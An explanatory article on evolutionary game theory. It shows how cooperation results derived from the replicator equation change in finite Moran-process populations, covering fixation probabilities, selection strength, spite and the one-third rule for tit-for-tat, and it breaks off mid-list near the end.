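# When conditions for cooperation derived for infinite populations fail in finite ones

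## The same game in an infinite and in a finite population

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviours spread when their success depends on what the rest of the population does. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it into biology in the 1970s by treating the payoff of a game as reproductive success. Players need not reason, because each carries a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain that this can happen either because successful players leave more offspring or because other players copy them.

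Cooperation has long been hard to explain because a cooperator typically gives up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else. Much of the theory concerns the payoffs under which cooperators spread anyway, and many of the resulting conditions come from a deterministic equation for infinitely many players. In a finite population, chance also affects who reproduces, so a strategy with better payoffs can die out and one with worse payoffs can take over.

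### Payoffs and the replicator equation

Suppose there are two strategies, A and B, where A is the cooperative one. Players meet in pairs, and four numbers describe what they earn:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

Let x be the share of A players in an infinite population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. An A player earns ax + b(1 − x) on average, and a B player earns cx + d(1 − x). The replicator equation makes a strategy's share grow when its payoff is above the population average and shrink when it is below. For two strategies it reduces to

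dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

The square bracket is A's payoff minus B's. It is a straight line in x, running from b − d when A is very rare to a − c when A is nearly universal, so the signs at the two ends determine everything about the direction of change. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, list three generic outcomes:

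| Outcome | Condition | What happens to x | Example (a, b, c, d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of A | a > c and b > d | Rises towards 1 from any start above 0 | (4, 2, 3, 1) |
| Coexistence | a < c and b > d | Settles at a stable mixture x* | (3, 4, 4, 1), x* = 3/4 |
| Coordination | a > c and b < d | Rises towards 1 from above x*, falls towards 0 from below it | (5, 1, 2, 3), x* = 2/5 |

Setting the bracket to zero gives the mixture, x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). The case where B dominates is the top row with the labels swapped. If a is also larger than d, that game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everybody would earn more if all cooperated, but each player earns more by defecting.

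"Cooperators dominate" therefore means that, at every value of x, a cooperator earns more than a defector in the same population at the same moment. This can be true even if cooperators are rare or the population as a whole earns little. In an infinite population, it is true exactly when a cooperator earns more than a defector against both a cooperator (a > c) and a defector (b > d), which rules out the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009), in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*, call this kind of game by-product mutualism.

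The consequence is very strong. Any positive starting share of cooperators, however tiny, grows until defectors are vanishingly rare. One cooperator per billion players wins as surely as a majority does. (Strictly, x approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so even here the last defector never quite disappears.)

### One step of the Moran process

The standard finite counterpart is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. It keeps the population at a fixed size N and changes at most one player at a time. Say that i of the N players use A. One step then goes as follows:

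1. Every player earns the average payoff from playing all the others. An A player gets [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1), and a B player gets [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1). The "− 1" terms are there because nobody plays against themselves.
2. Payoffs determine fitness, which is f for A players and g for B players.
3. One player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
4. The offspring has its parent's strategy and takes the place of a randomly selected player.

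For example, suppose three of ten players use A and have a fitness of 1.01, while the other seven use B and have a fitness of 1. The number of A players rises if an A player reproduces (probability 3.03/10.03) and its offspring replaces a B player (probability 7/10), which has a combined probability of 21.15%. The number falls with a probability of 20.94%. In the remaining 58% of steps, the offspring replaces a player of its own kind and nothing changes. If A had no advantage, both probabilities would be 21%. Selection therefore changes the probabilities only slightly, and the number of A players falls almost as often as it rises.

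Without mutation, a strategy that has died out cannot return, so the process eventually ends in all A or all B. This happens even in a coexistence game, for which the replicator equation predicts a permanent mixture.

The two models are nonetheless closely related. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, let N grow in the Moran process and found that the random part of the motion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, leaving a variant of the replicator equation that divides the rate of change by the population's average fitness. This variant has the same resting points as the standard equation and differs only in speed, with change fast when average fitness is low and slow when it is high, as *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes. When payoffs have little effect on fitness, average fitness hardly varies and the variant reduces to the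 standard equation. *Replicator dynamics as the large population limit of a discrete Moran process* (2025) contains a proof for that case.

An approximation that is good for a limited period may still predict the final outcome poorly. In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025), the replicator equation describes the random process at first, and the process moves to one of its end states only later.

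### The probability of a takeover

Takeover of the whole population by one strategy is called fixation. The fixation probability of A, written ρ(A), is the chance that a single A player in a population of B players ends up with descendants filling the entire population. For the Moran process there is an exact formula:

ρ(A) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1, i runs from 1 to k, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitnesses of A and B when there are i A players. Written out, the denominator is 1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁/f₁)(g₂/f₂) + … , with N terms in all.

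To derive ρ(A), let φᵢ be A's chance of takeover when it has i players. Since the number of A players changes by at most one per step, φᵢ depends only on φᵢ₋₁ and φᵢ₊₁. Rearranging that relation shows that going from i to i + 1 A players raises the chance by gᵢ/fᵢ times as much as going from i − 1 to i. These increases add up to 1, because the chance of takeover is 0 with no A players and 1 with N of them. That determines the first increase, which is ρ(A).

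Each product multiplies the ratios of B's fitness to A's as the number of A players rises from one to k. Where A is fitter, the ratio is below 1, which shrinks the products and raises the takeover probability. The ratio for a lone A player appears in all N − 1 products, while the ratio for a lone remaining B player appears only in the last, so a fitness disadvantage lowers a mutant's chance of takeover more when the mutant is rare than when it is common.

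If the strategies are equally fit at every mix, all the products equal 1, the denominator is N, and the fixation probability is 1/N. This also follows without algebra, because one of the N players will eventually be the ancestor of everybody, and each is equally likely to be that player. The replicator equation predicts no change in the neutral case, so it has no counterpart to this random takeover.

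The simplest case with selection gives A a fitness of r at every mix and B a fitness of 1. Every ratio is then 1/r, the sum is a geometric series, and the formula becomes (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ). These are the results for a 1% advantage and, for comparison, a 1% disadvantage:

| N | Neutral chance | Chance at fitness 1.01 | Multiple of neutral | Chance at fitness 0.99 | Multiple of neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
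| 10 | 10% | 10.5% | 1.05 | 9.6% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.57% | 1.57 | 0.58% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99% | 9.90 | 0.00004% | 0.0004 |

Among ten players, a 1% advantage barely changes a mutant's chance of taking over. Among a hundred, it raises that chance by more than half, but a mutant with a 1% disadvantage still takes over more than half as often as a neutral one. Selection clearly separates good mutants from bad ones only at a thousand players. Even then, about 99 in 100 advantageous mutants die out, usually while they are still very rare, whereas all of them succeed under the replicator equation.

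### Selection strength, and why its product with N matters

A player's fitness usually depends on more than the game. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues represent the game's contribution with a number w between 0 and 1, called the selection strength. Fitness equals 1 − w + w × payoff, so the game has no effect when w = 0, and fitness equals the payoff when w = 1.

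In the replicator equation w has hardly any work to do. The fitness difference between A and B is w times the payoff difference, so the equation becomes

dx/dt = w x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

When time is measured in units of 1/w, the selection strength w drops out. Changing w therefore changes only how fast the population evolves, and it still passes through the same mixtures in the same order and ends at the same place. With a constant fitness advantage of 1%, A needs about 919 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. With an advantage of 0.1%, it needs about 9,190. Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) make the general point in *Universality of weak selection* that selection strength sets the time scale but not the direction of selection or the stability of the resting points.

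In a finite population, w cannot be removed this way. For small w, the ratio gᵢ/fᵢ is roughly 1 minus w times the payoff difference at that mix. Multiplying up to N − 1 such ratios gives approximately e raised to the power −Nw × (average payoff difference). The takeover probability therefore depends on the product Nw, provided payoff differences are of ordinary size. If Nw is far below 1, all the products are near 1 and every mutant's chance of taking over is near 1/N, whatever the game. If Nw is large, the products become either tiny or enormous, and the payoffs determine whether a mutant is likely to take over.

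A neutral takeover lasts about N generations, so an advantage of w per generation adds up to about Nw over that time.

Cremer and colleagues studied the boundary between the two regimes. They started a Prisoner's Dilemma with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and gave defectors a constant fitness advantage s. For a population of size N, their formula for the chance that cooperators take over simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(Ns/2)). That is 49% when Ns is 0.1, 38% when it is 1 and 0.7% when it is 10. They placed the boundary at about N = 2.5/s, based on how extinction times change with population size. For a 1% advantage, that is 250 players. The boundary is gradual, and at that size cooperators still take over about 22% of the time.

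Papers differ on what "weak selection" means. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2009), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, require w to be much smaller than 1/N, so that Nw is also small. Elsewhere the phrase may mean only that w is small. A population of 1,000 with w = 0.01 meets the looser definition but not the stricter one, because Nw is 10. The table above shows how large the effects of selection can be at that value.

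With more than two strategies, w can have an even larger effect on the outcome. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) showed in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that raising w can change which strategy is most common in the long run.

### How long a takeover takes

The fixation time is the mean number of steps a single mutant's strategy needs to take over, counting only the cases in which it does. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring derive a fixation time of N(N − 1) steps for a neutral mutant. One generation is N steps, so this equals N − 1 generations. For a population of 100, it is 9,900 steps, or 99 generations.

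The mean time is much shorter when it includes mutants that die out. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, also give the mean time until the population is uniform again, whether the mutant takes over or dies out. For a neutral mutant this is N(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps. With 100 players, that is about 518 steps, or about five generations, because 99 in 100 neutral mutants die out, most of them quickly.

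Antal and Scheuring proved that in any two-strategy game, a successful A mutant among B players takes exactly as long on average to take over as a successful B mutant among A players, even when one strategy is better. With the 1% advantage in a population of 1,000, an A mutant is about 21,000 times as likely to take over as a B mutant, but the mean time is the same for those that succeed. This is because each route by which A takes over, run backwards, is a route by which B takes over. The two probabilities differ by the same factor for every route, so short and long routes occur in the same proportions in both directions.

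An advantage can even slow a strategy's takeover. Altrock and Traulsen found that when Nw is small, the fixation time differs from the neutral one by a fraction of roughly [(b − d) − (a − c)] × Nw/36. This fraction is positive if A dominates but its advantage shrinks as it spreads, so A's successful takeovers then take longer than neutral ones. The effect is tiny at such small Nw, about half a percent when b − d = 3, a − c = 1 and Nw = 0.1.

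A toy model in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (Altrock, Traulsen and Galla, 2012) makes it easier to see why an advantage can slow a mutant's successful takeover. The population has four players, and the mutant has an advantage only while it is alone. With no advantage, a successful takeover takes 5 steps on average. When the advantage is so large that a lone mutant cannot die out, the average is 9. Without the advantage, a mutant that falls back to a single player is often lost, so the successful takeovers are mostly quick ones. The advantage lets slower takeovers succeed too, which raises the average.

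### Favoured, probable and fast

Solving the replicator equation for a dominance game shows which strategy selection favours, how likely it is to take over and how long that takes. The dominant strategy wins with certainty, and the solution gives the time it needs to reach any chosen share short of 100%. In a finite population, these are three separate calculations, and a strategy that does well on one may do badly on another. The mutant with a 1% advantage among 1,000 players is 9.9 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, but it still nearly always fails.

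The word "favoured" also needs care, because it has two meanings in finite populations. Both appear in Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*:

- **Favoured over a neutral mutant** means ρ(A) > 1/N. A single A player does better than it would if the game had no effect on fitness.
- **Favoured over the other strategy** means ρ(A) > ρ(B). A single A player among Bs is more likely to take over than a single B player among As.

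The neutral comparison matters for whether A can get established. If each birth produces an A mutant with a small probability u, a population of Bs switches to A at a rate of Nρ(A)u per generation. This rate equals u for a neutral mutant and exceeds u when selection helps A spread. The comparison between strategies matters over the long run because, if rare mutations arise equally often in both directions, the population spends more of its time in the state that is easier to enter than to leave.

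The two meanings always agree when the advantage is constant, whatever the population size, but they can disagree when it depends on the mix, as in the coordination game from the first table, (5, 1, 2, 3). For a population of ten with w = 0.1, the exact formula gives ρ(A) = 8.2% and ρ(B) = 6.6%, against a neutral chance of 10%. Selection therefore favours A over B while making it harder for either to replace the other. With rare, symmetric mutations, the population would be all A about 55% of the time and would switch less often than without selection.

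Coexistence games can show the opposite pattern. For payoffs of (1.9, 1.1, 2, 1) with fitness equal to payoff, Taylor and colleagues found that both strategies were more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant in populations of 30 to 649.

The disagreement arises because the two comparisons weight the mixes of strategies differently. The ratio ρ(B)/ρ(A) is the product of the fitness ratios gᵢ/fᵢ, each appearing once, so every mix counts equally. In the formula for ρ(A), the ratios for mixes where A is rare appear most often. A strategy that does poorly when rare and well when common, as A does in the coordination game, therefore fares better in the comparison with its rival than in the comparison with a neutral mutant. Sample and Allen add that for large populations under weak selection, the condition for beating a neutral mutant also depends on the order in which the two limits are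 taken, while the condition for beating the other strategy does not.

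## A game that cooperators should win but lose in small populations

In the game (3.1, 1.02, 3, 1), a cooperator earns slightly more than a defector whether the partner cooperates (3.1 rather than 3) or defects (1.02 rather than 1). Cooperation therefore dominates, and under the replicator equation cooperators take over from any starting share.

Taylor and colleagues studied this game in the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff (w = 1) and found that selection favours defectors in populations of up to 21 players. Conditions become more favourable to cooperators in stages as the population size N grows, but cooperators have the advantage at every mix of the two strategies only when N is at least 102. The table gives the five ranges of N and, for one population size in each range, the exact fixation probabilities as multiples of the neutral probability, 1/N.

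| N | Who earns more | Who beats a neutral mutant | Example | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 21 | B at every mix | B only | N = 20 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 22 to 30 | Whichever is common enough | B only | N = 30 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 31 to 50 | Whichever is common enough | Neither | N = 50 | 0.997 | 0.74 |
| 51 to 101 | Whichever is common enough | A only | N = 100 | 1.72 | 0.31 |
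| 102 and above | A at every mix | A only | N = 1,000 | About 20 | Almost 0 |

In the three middle ranges, the game works like a coordination game. With 50 players, for example, cooperators earn less than defectors when there are 13 or fewer cooperators, and more when there are 14 or more.

Taylor and colleagues classify finite-population games by asking two questions about each strategy. Does a lone mutant earn more than the residents around it? Does it take over more often than a neutral mutant would? The four answers could combine in 16 ways, but the paper contains a proof that only eight are possible:

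| Lone mutants that earn more than the residents | Mutants that can beat the neutral chance |
|---|---|
| A only | A only |
| B only | B only |
| Both | A only, B only, or both |
| Neither | A only, B only, or neither |

This payoff matrix passes through five of these scenarios as the population size N changes, but it has only one outcome in an infinite population.

### Help that goes only to rivals

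The reversal happens because players don't play against themselves, so a cooperator cannot benefit from its own help. In a population of ten with five cooperators, each cooperator meets four cooperators and five defectors and earns 1.94 on average. Each defector meets five cooperators and four defectors and earns 2.11. A cooperator would earn more than a defector against the same nine partners, but the defector earns more here because it has one more cooperator among its partners.

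Subtracting B's average payoff from A's when there are i cooperators gives

π(A) − π(B) = [(a − c)i + (b − d)(N − i) − (a − d)] / (N − 1).

With x = i/N, this becomes

π(A) − π(B) = N/(N − 1) × [(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x) − (a − d)/N].

The first two terms in the bracket are the payoff difference from the replicator equation. The third corrects for the fact that individuals don't play against themselves, a game that would have earned a cooperator a and a defector d. This correction works against cooperators whenever a population of cooperators earns more than a population of defectors (a > d).

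In this game the correction is 2.1/N. The cooperators' advantage in an infinite population rises from 0.02 when they are rare to 0.1 when they are common. At N = 20 the correction is 0.105, which exceeds the advantage whatever the proportion of cooperators. At N = 1,000 the correction is 0.0021 and hardly matters.

The payoff difference changes linearly with i, so cooperators earn more at every mix if they do so both when there is one cooperator and when there is one defector. These two requirements are the dominance conditions for a finite population:

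- **One cooperator:** b − d > (c − d)/(N − 1)
- **One defector:** a − c > (a − b)/(N − 1)

The left side of each condition is what a player gains per game by cooperating. The right side is how much its cooperation raises the average payoff of each other player, who meets it in only one of N − 1 games. Cooperating therefore gives a player an advantage over the others only if it gains more than each of them does.

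For this game the first condition is 0.02 > 2/(N − 1), which requires N above 101. (At exactly 101, a lone cooperator earns the same as the defectors.) The second is 0.1 > 2.08/(N − 1), which requires N above 21.8. The smallest populations that meet these conditions are 102 and 22, the boundaries in the first table. Taylor and colleagues also give a shorter test, which compares both b − d and a − c with (a − d)/N and puts the boundaries at about 105 and 21.

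Both boundaries come entirely from the payoffs. They don't depend on the selection strength w, and they would remain if reproduction followed payoffs without any randomness.

The population has to be this large because a cooperator gives a partner up to 100 times as much as it gains. In the dominance game from the earlier table, (4, 2, 3, 1), a cooperator gains 1 and gives 2. The infinite-population condition therefore holds from N = 4. The correction assumes that players compete with the same people they help. If the benefits went to outsiders, cooperating would not strengthen a player's rivals.

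### Two players, and spite

With two players, the outcome is undecided only when one is a cooperator and the other a defector. The cooperator earns b and the defector earns c, so a and d don't affect who wins, and both dominance conditions reduce to b > c. Here b is 1.02 and c is 3, so the cooperator takes over with probability b/(b + c), or about 25%, compared with 50% under neutral drift.

Taylor and colleagues proved that whichever strategy earns more in a mixed pair is favoured in all sufficiently small populations, even if it loses in large ones. They also found that if A dominates in an infinite population and earns more than B in a mixed pair (b > c), selection favours A at every population size N. Cooperative strategies often fail the second condition, because a defector who meets a cooperator usually earns more than the cooperator does.

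Defection in this game is an example of spite. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, define spite as harming others even when it also harms oneself, and they list finite population size among the factors that allow it to persist. Suppose one of the five cooperators in the ten-player example switches to defection. Its payoff falls by 0.06, while the other cooperators lose 0.23 each and the defectors lose 0.22 each. Because the player who switched loses the least, its chance of reproducing improves in a population of fixed size.

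The game (3, 1, 3, 1) isolates this effect. A player's strategy doesn't affect its own payoff, but cooperating raises the partner's by 2. Under the replicator equation, the mix of strategies never changes. But in the Moran process with w = 1, Taylor and colleagues found that, for any population size N, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/(2N) and a lone defector with probability 3/(2N).

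The first of these results follows from the fixation formula. A defector in a population with i cooperators has as many cooperating partners as a cooperator in a population with i + 1, so gᵢ = fᵢ₊₁. Most factors in the product of the first k ratios then cancel, leaving (N − 1 + 2k)/(N − 1). Adding the initial 1 to the sum of these products gives a denominator of 2N.

The total effect does not fade in large populations. The defectors' advantage at each mix shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but a neutral takeover lasts about N generations, which offsets the decline. The effect matters only when the infinite-population payoff difference is zero or very small, because any fixed difference adds up to more as N grows and eventually outweighs this effect.

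### What counts as stable in a finite population

A strategy is evolutionarily stable, in John Maynard Smith's standard sense, if rare mutants cannot beat it once everybody uses it. Defection in this game is not evolutionarily stable in an infinite population, because a rare cooperator earns 1.02 and the defectors earn 1.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy to finite populations and to contests with any number of players. Schaffer's equilibrium condition requires that a single deviant earn no more than the other members of the population. Defection meets this condition up to N = 101. A separate stability condition covers several deviants at once. With 21 or fewer players, defectors out-earn any number of cooperators, but with 50 players they do so only when there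 are at most 13 cooperators.

Nowak and colleagues added the requirement that selection must also make the mutant less likely to take over than a neutral one. With w = 1, defection meets both requirements only up to N = 50. In populations of 51 to 101 players, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors (or the same, at 101) but still takes over more often than a neutral mutant. Its early disadvantage is small enough that cooperators sometimes increase by chance until selection favors them.

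### The threshold under weak selection

The boundaries for beating a neutral mutant depend on w. The exact formula has no simple solution for N, but it does when Nw is far below 1. With gᵢ/fᵢ ≈ 1 − w[π(A) − π(B)], as before, multiplying the ratios amounts to adding up payoff differences. The difference at i cooperators appears in N − i of the products, which gives

ρ(A) ≈ 1/N + (w/N²) Σᵢ (N − i)[π(A) − π(B)].

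Substituting the payoff difference and summing from i = 1 to N − 1 gives

ρ(A) ≈ 1/N + (w/6N) × [N(a + 2b − c − 2d) − (2a + b + c − 4d)].

A cooperator is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if

N(a + 2b − c − 2d) > 2a + b + c − 4d.

In this game the condition is 0.14N > 6.22, so N must be above 44.4. In very large populations the constant on the right becomes negligible, and the condition becomes a + 2b > c + 2d, which for coordination games is the one-third rule.

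The comparison with the other strategy counts each mix once instead of N − i times. The condition for ρ(A) > ρ(B) is N(a + b − c − d) > 2(a − d), or 0.12N > 4.2, so N must be above 35. Swapping the labels in the first condition shows that defectors beat a neutral mutant only below N = 29. The exact formula puts all three changes at somewhat larger populations when w = 1:

| First N at which | Nw far below 1 | w = 1 |
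|---|---|---|
| A defector does worse than a neutral mutant | 30 | 31 |
| A cooperator is more likely to take over than a defector | 36 | 40 |
| A cooperator does better than a neutral mutant | 45 | 51 |

The thresholds are higher at w = 1 because the process depends on ratios of fitness. Most players earn about 1 when cooperators are rare and about 3 when cooperators are common, so a payoff disadvantage early in a takeover is a larger fraction of fitness than an equal advantage near the end. The gap between the columns is modest because the payoffs of A and B differ by only a few percent in populations of this size, which makes selection fairly mild even at w = 1.

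The weak-selection result does not depend on the details of the Moran process. Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof (2006), in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, obtained the same expansion by treating the share of cooperators as a continuous quantity with random fluctuations. They found that the expansion has the same form, with w rescaled, when one player copies another and when the whole population reproduces at once. Traulsen and Hauert also report that it holds for many processes.

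### A game in which small populations never help

A small population does not reverse every prediction of the replicator equation, and the donation game is a useful check on this. In its one-shot version, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit, and a defector does nothing. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the payoffs are (2, −1, 3, 0), so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

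Here the formula for the payoff difference gives the same result at every mix:

π(A) − π(B) = −cost − benefit/(N − 1).

In an infinite population, cooperators earn 1 less than defectors. With ten players they earn 1.33 less, with four players 2 less, and with two players 4 less. The infinite-population result that cooperators earn less than defectors holds at every population size, and the gap is wider in small populations.

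Individual cooperators can still take over by luck, like the mutants with a 1% disadvantage discussed earlier, but selection never favours them.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* analyzes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defectors have the same advantage regardless of the proportion of cooperators. In a population of 20, cooperators have a reasonable chance of taking over only when selection is very weak, even though that chance rises exponentially with their initial number.

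### Why a dominant mutant usually fails

In the game (3.1, 1.02, 3, 1), cooperators are better off at every mix once N reaches 102, but most cooperator mutants still die out. Antal and Scheuring calculated what happens to the chance of success as N grows. While cooperators are rare in a very large population, nearly all partners are defectors, so cooperators earn about b and defectors about d. Every ratio gᵢ/fᵢ that matters is then close to d/b, and with w = 1 the denominator of the fixation formula becomes

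1 + d/b + (d/b)² + … = 1/(1 − d/b).

The probability of takeover therefore approaches 1 − d/b. In this game it is 1 − 1/1.02, or just under 2%. On average, about 51 cooperator mutants must appear before one takes over, even in a population of a billion. Weaker selection lowers the probability further. At w = 0.1, the same calculation with fitness instead of payoff gives 0.2%.

The limit does not depend on the payoffs a and c. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3.1 to 31 would leave the limiting chance at 2%, because a mutant's survival mostly depends on what happens before cooperators meet each other often.

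As N grows, a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators shrinks exponentially, while a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors levels off. With rare, symmetric mutations, a large population therefore spends nearly all its time in cooperation, as the replicator equation predicts.

### Why dominance does not guarantee a quick takeover

When Nw is small, an advantage that shrinks as the strategy spreads makes successful takeovers slower than neutral ones, according to the earlier formula for fixation time. This can happen in other dominance games, but in this one the cooperators' advantage grows as they spread, from 0.02 to 0.1 in a large population, so weak selection makes their successful takeovers slightly faster than neutral ones.

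Altrock, Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Stochastic slowdown in evolutionary processes*, studied several models with 20 players. In one, the mutant is always fitter than the residents, but its advantage declines steadily as mutants become more common. Over a range of weak selection strengths, mutants that take over the population take longer on average to do so than neutral ones. In another model, the mutant has a constant advantage while there are at most 11 mutants and none after that. The delay reaches about 10%. If the advantage ends earlier, the delay can be much larger, up to 400% in some versions.

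In a later paper on games, Altrock and colleagues examined how long a single defector takes to take over a population of 20 in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors earn 5 against cooperators and nothing against each other, while cooperators earn 1 against each other and −0.1 against defectors. Defectors always have the higher payoff, but their lead shrinks as they spread. Without selection, a takeover lasts 380 steps on average. With selection strengths below about 0.07 (on a scale where fitness is e raised to the strength times the payoff), a successful defector takes up to about 4% longer. Under very strong selection, it takes only about 71 steps.

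Altrock and colleagues traced the delay by counting how long the population spends at each number of defectors. Selection shortens the time spent with few defectors and lengthens it with many. When selection is weak, the extra time near the end exceeds the time saved at the start. Stronger selection shortens more of the process, and the total time falls below the neutral value.

The range of selection strengths that causes a delay shrinks in proportion to 1/N. However, in the models where the advantage stops at a certain point, the largest percentage delay hardly changes with N. A large population in these models can therefore have nearly the same percentage delay as a small one, but only when selection is correspondingly weaker.

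Under strong selection, a dominant strategy can also take over a small population more slowly than a neutral one would. Antal and Scheuring found this with w = 1 in games with payoffs (5, 2, c, 1) when c is only slightly below 5. The dominant strategy spreads easily at first but has almost no advantage over the last few opponents.

This slowness disappears in large populations if w is held fixed. The fixation time in a dominance game grows roughly as N ln N steps, much more slowly than the neutral time of N(N − 1) steps or the exponentially long times of coexistence games. For the game (3.1, 1.02, 3, 1) with w = 1, Antal and Scheuring's approximation gives about 81 N ln N steps. In a population of a million, the few cooperator mutants that take over would need on the order of 1,000 generations to do so, whereas a neutral mutant that takes over would need about a million.

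## Tit-for-tat against constant defection: the one-third rule and its limits

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator can earn less than the defectors around it, yet selection in a finite population can favour its takeover. This is the opposite of the previous game, where cooperators had the better payoffs but lost in small populations.

Nowak and colleagues analysed two strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players repeat. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever its partner did in the round before. Constant defection never cooperates. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Over ten rounds the totals are:

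| Player | Partner | Course of the game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Ten rounds of cooperation | a = 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defector | Exploited once, then nine rounds of mutual defection | b = 9 |
| Defector | Tit-for-tat | Exploits once, then nine rounds of mutual defection | c = 14 |
| Defector | Defector | Ten rounds of mutual defection | d = 10 |

Since 30 exceeds 14 and 9 is less than 10, this is a coordination game. The unstable mixture is x* = (10 − 9)/(30 − 9 − 14 + 10) = 1/17, or about 5.9% tit-for-tat. Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat takes over from any share above 1/17 and dies out from any share below it. A new mutant in an infinite population starts with a share of practically zero, so it always fails. Explanations of how reciprocity began therefore tended to add an assumption, such as several cooperators appearing at once or in a cluster.

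In a finite population, the barrier of 1/17 corresponds to a number of tit-for-tat players, and a single mutant's descendants can exceed that number by chance. The table gives the number for several population sizes, along with the exact probability that a single tit-for-tat player's descendants take over the population when fitness equals payoff (w = 1).

| N | Tit-for-tat players needed to out-earn defectors | Chance of takeover, as a multiple of 1/N |
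|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 590 | Almost 0 |

A single tit-for-tat mutant is more likely than a neutral one to take over a population of defectors when N is between 4 and roughly 880. Nowak and colleagues found the same pattern, with the advantage peaking at intermediate population sizes, for a wide range of payoffs and selection strengths. In very small populations, tit-for-tat does poorly because a cooperator's help goes to a direct competitor, the same effect that reversed the result in the previous game. In very large ones, the mutant's descendants must multiply against selection for too long before they earn more than the defectors.

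Constant defection meets the standard definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy here, because a rare tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defectors earn 10, but this protects it less than it seems to. Nowak and colleagues asked how likely a mutant can be to take over when b and d are fixed, with d larger than b, but a and c are free. If N is large, c is zero and a is enormous, the mutant is almost certain to take over once it has a second copy, and with w = 1 its overall chance approaches b/(b + d). For b = 9 and d = 10, that is 47%. If the payoffs are fixed instead and N grows, the chance falls to zero. Defection is therefore safe in a large enough population, but how large depends on the payoffs.

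### How many rounds it takes

Longer games help tit-for-tat because it loses only the first round to a defector but gains from every round with another tit-for-tat player. With n rounds, the payoffs are a = 3n, b = n − 1, c = n + 4 and d = n, which gives x* = 1/(2n − 3) when n is above 2. With two rounds or fewer, tit-for-tat never earns more than a defector, whatever the mix of the two strategies.

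With these payoffs, the earlier first-order condition for beating a neutral mutant when Nw is far below 1 becomes

N(2n − 6) > 4n + 3.

The corresponding condition for tit-for-tat to be more likely to take over than a defector is N(2n − 5) > 4n.

| Rounds | x* | Smallest N at which tit-for-tat beats a neutral mutant | Smallest N at which it beats defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Never | Never |
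| 3 | 1/3 | Never | 13 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/17 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 1/197 | 3 | 3 |

With two players, no number of rounds is enough, because the defector always finishes 5 points ahead. With three players, tit-for-tat needs more than 10.5 rounds on average, and with four it needs more than 6.75. In large populations it needs just over three.

Three rounds is also the length at which the unstable mixture is exactly one third.

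### The one-third rule

As noted earlier, the first-order condition reduces to a + 2b > c + 2d in large populations. Rearranged, this is a − c > 2(d − b): the advantage of A when common must be more than twice its disadvantage when rare. In a coordination game, x* = (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)], so the condition amounts to

x* < 1/3.

Under the one-third rule of Nowak and colleagues, a single A player in a large population with sufficiently weak selection is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant would be if the unstable mixture contains less than one third A. Equivalently, A must earn more than B when A makes up one third of the population, which means (a + 2b)/3 > (c + 2d)/3.

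The rule reduces a question about chance in a finite population to one about payoffs in an infinite population. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, note that measuring a small fixation probability directly would require repeating an experiment about as many times as there are individuals in the population, whereas the rule requires only comparing fitness at one frequency.

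The advantage the rule predicts is small. For the ten-round game in a population of 100 with w = 0.0001 (Nw = 0.01), tit-for-tat's chance of takeover is about 1.023%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant.

### Why one third

Ohtsuki and colleagues explained the one-third figure by counting whom players meet during an invasion attempt, which starts with one A player and ends when A has died out or taken over. The count includes failed attempts, which are the majority, because payoffs during the early steps affect how many attempts fail.

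1. For a neutral mutant, the population spends an average of N/j steps with j players of type A. This is N steps at j = 1 and about one step at j = N − 1.
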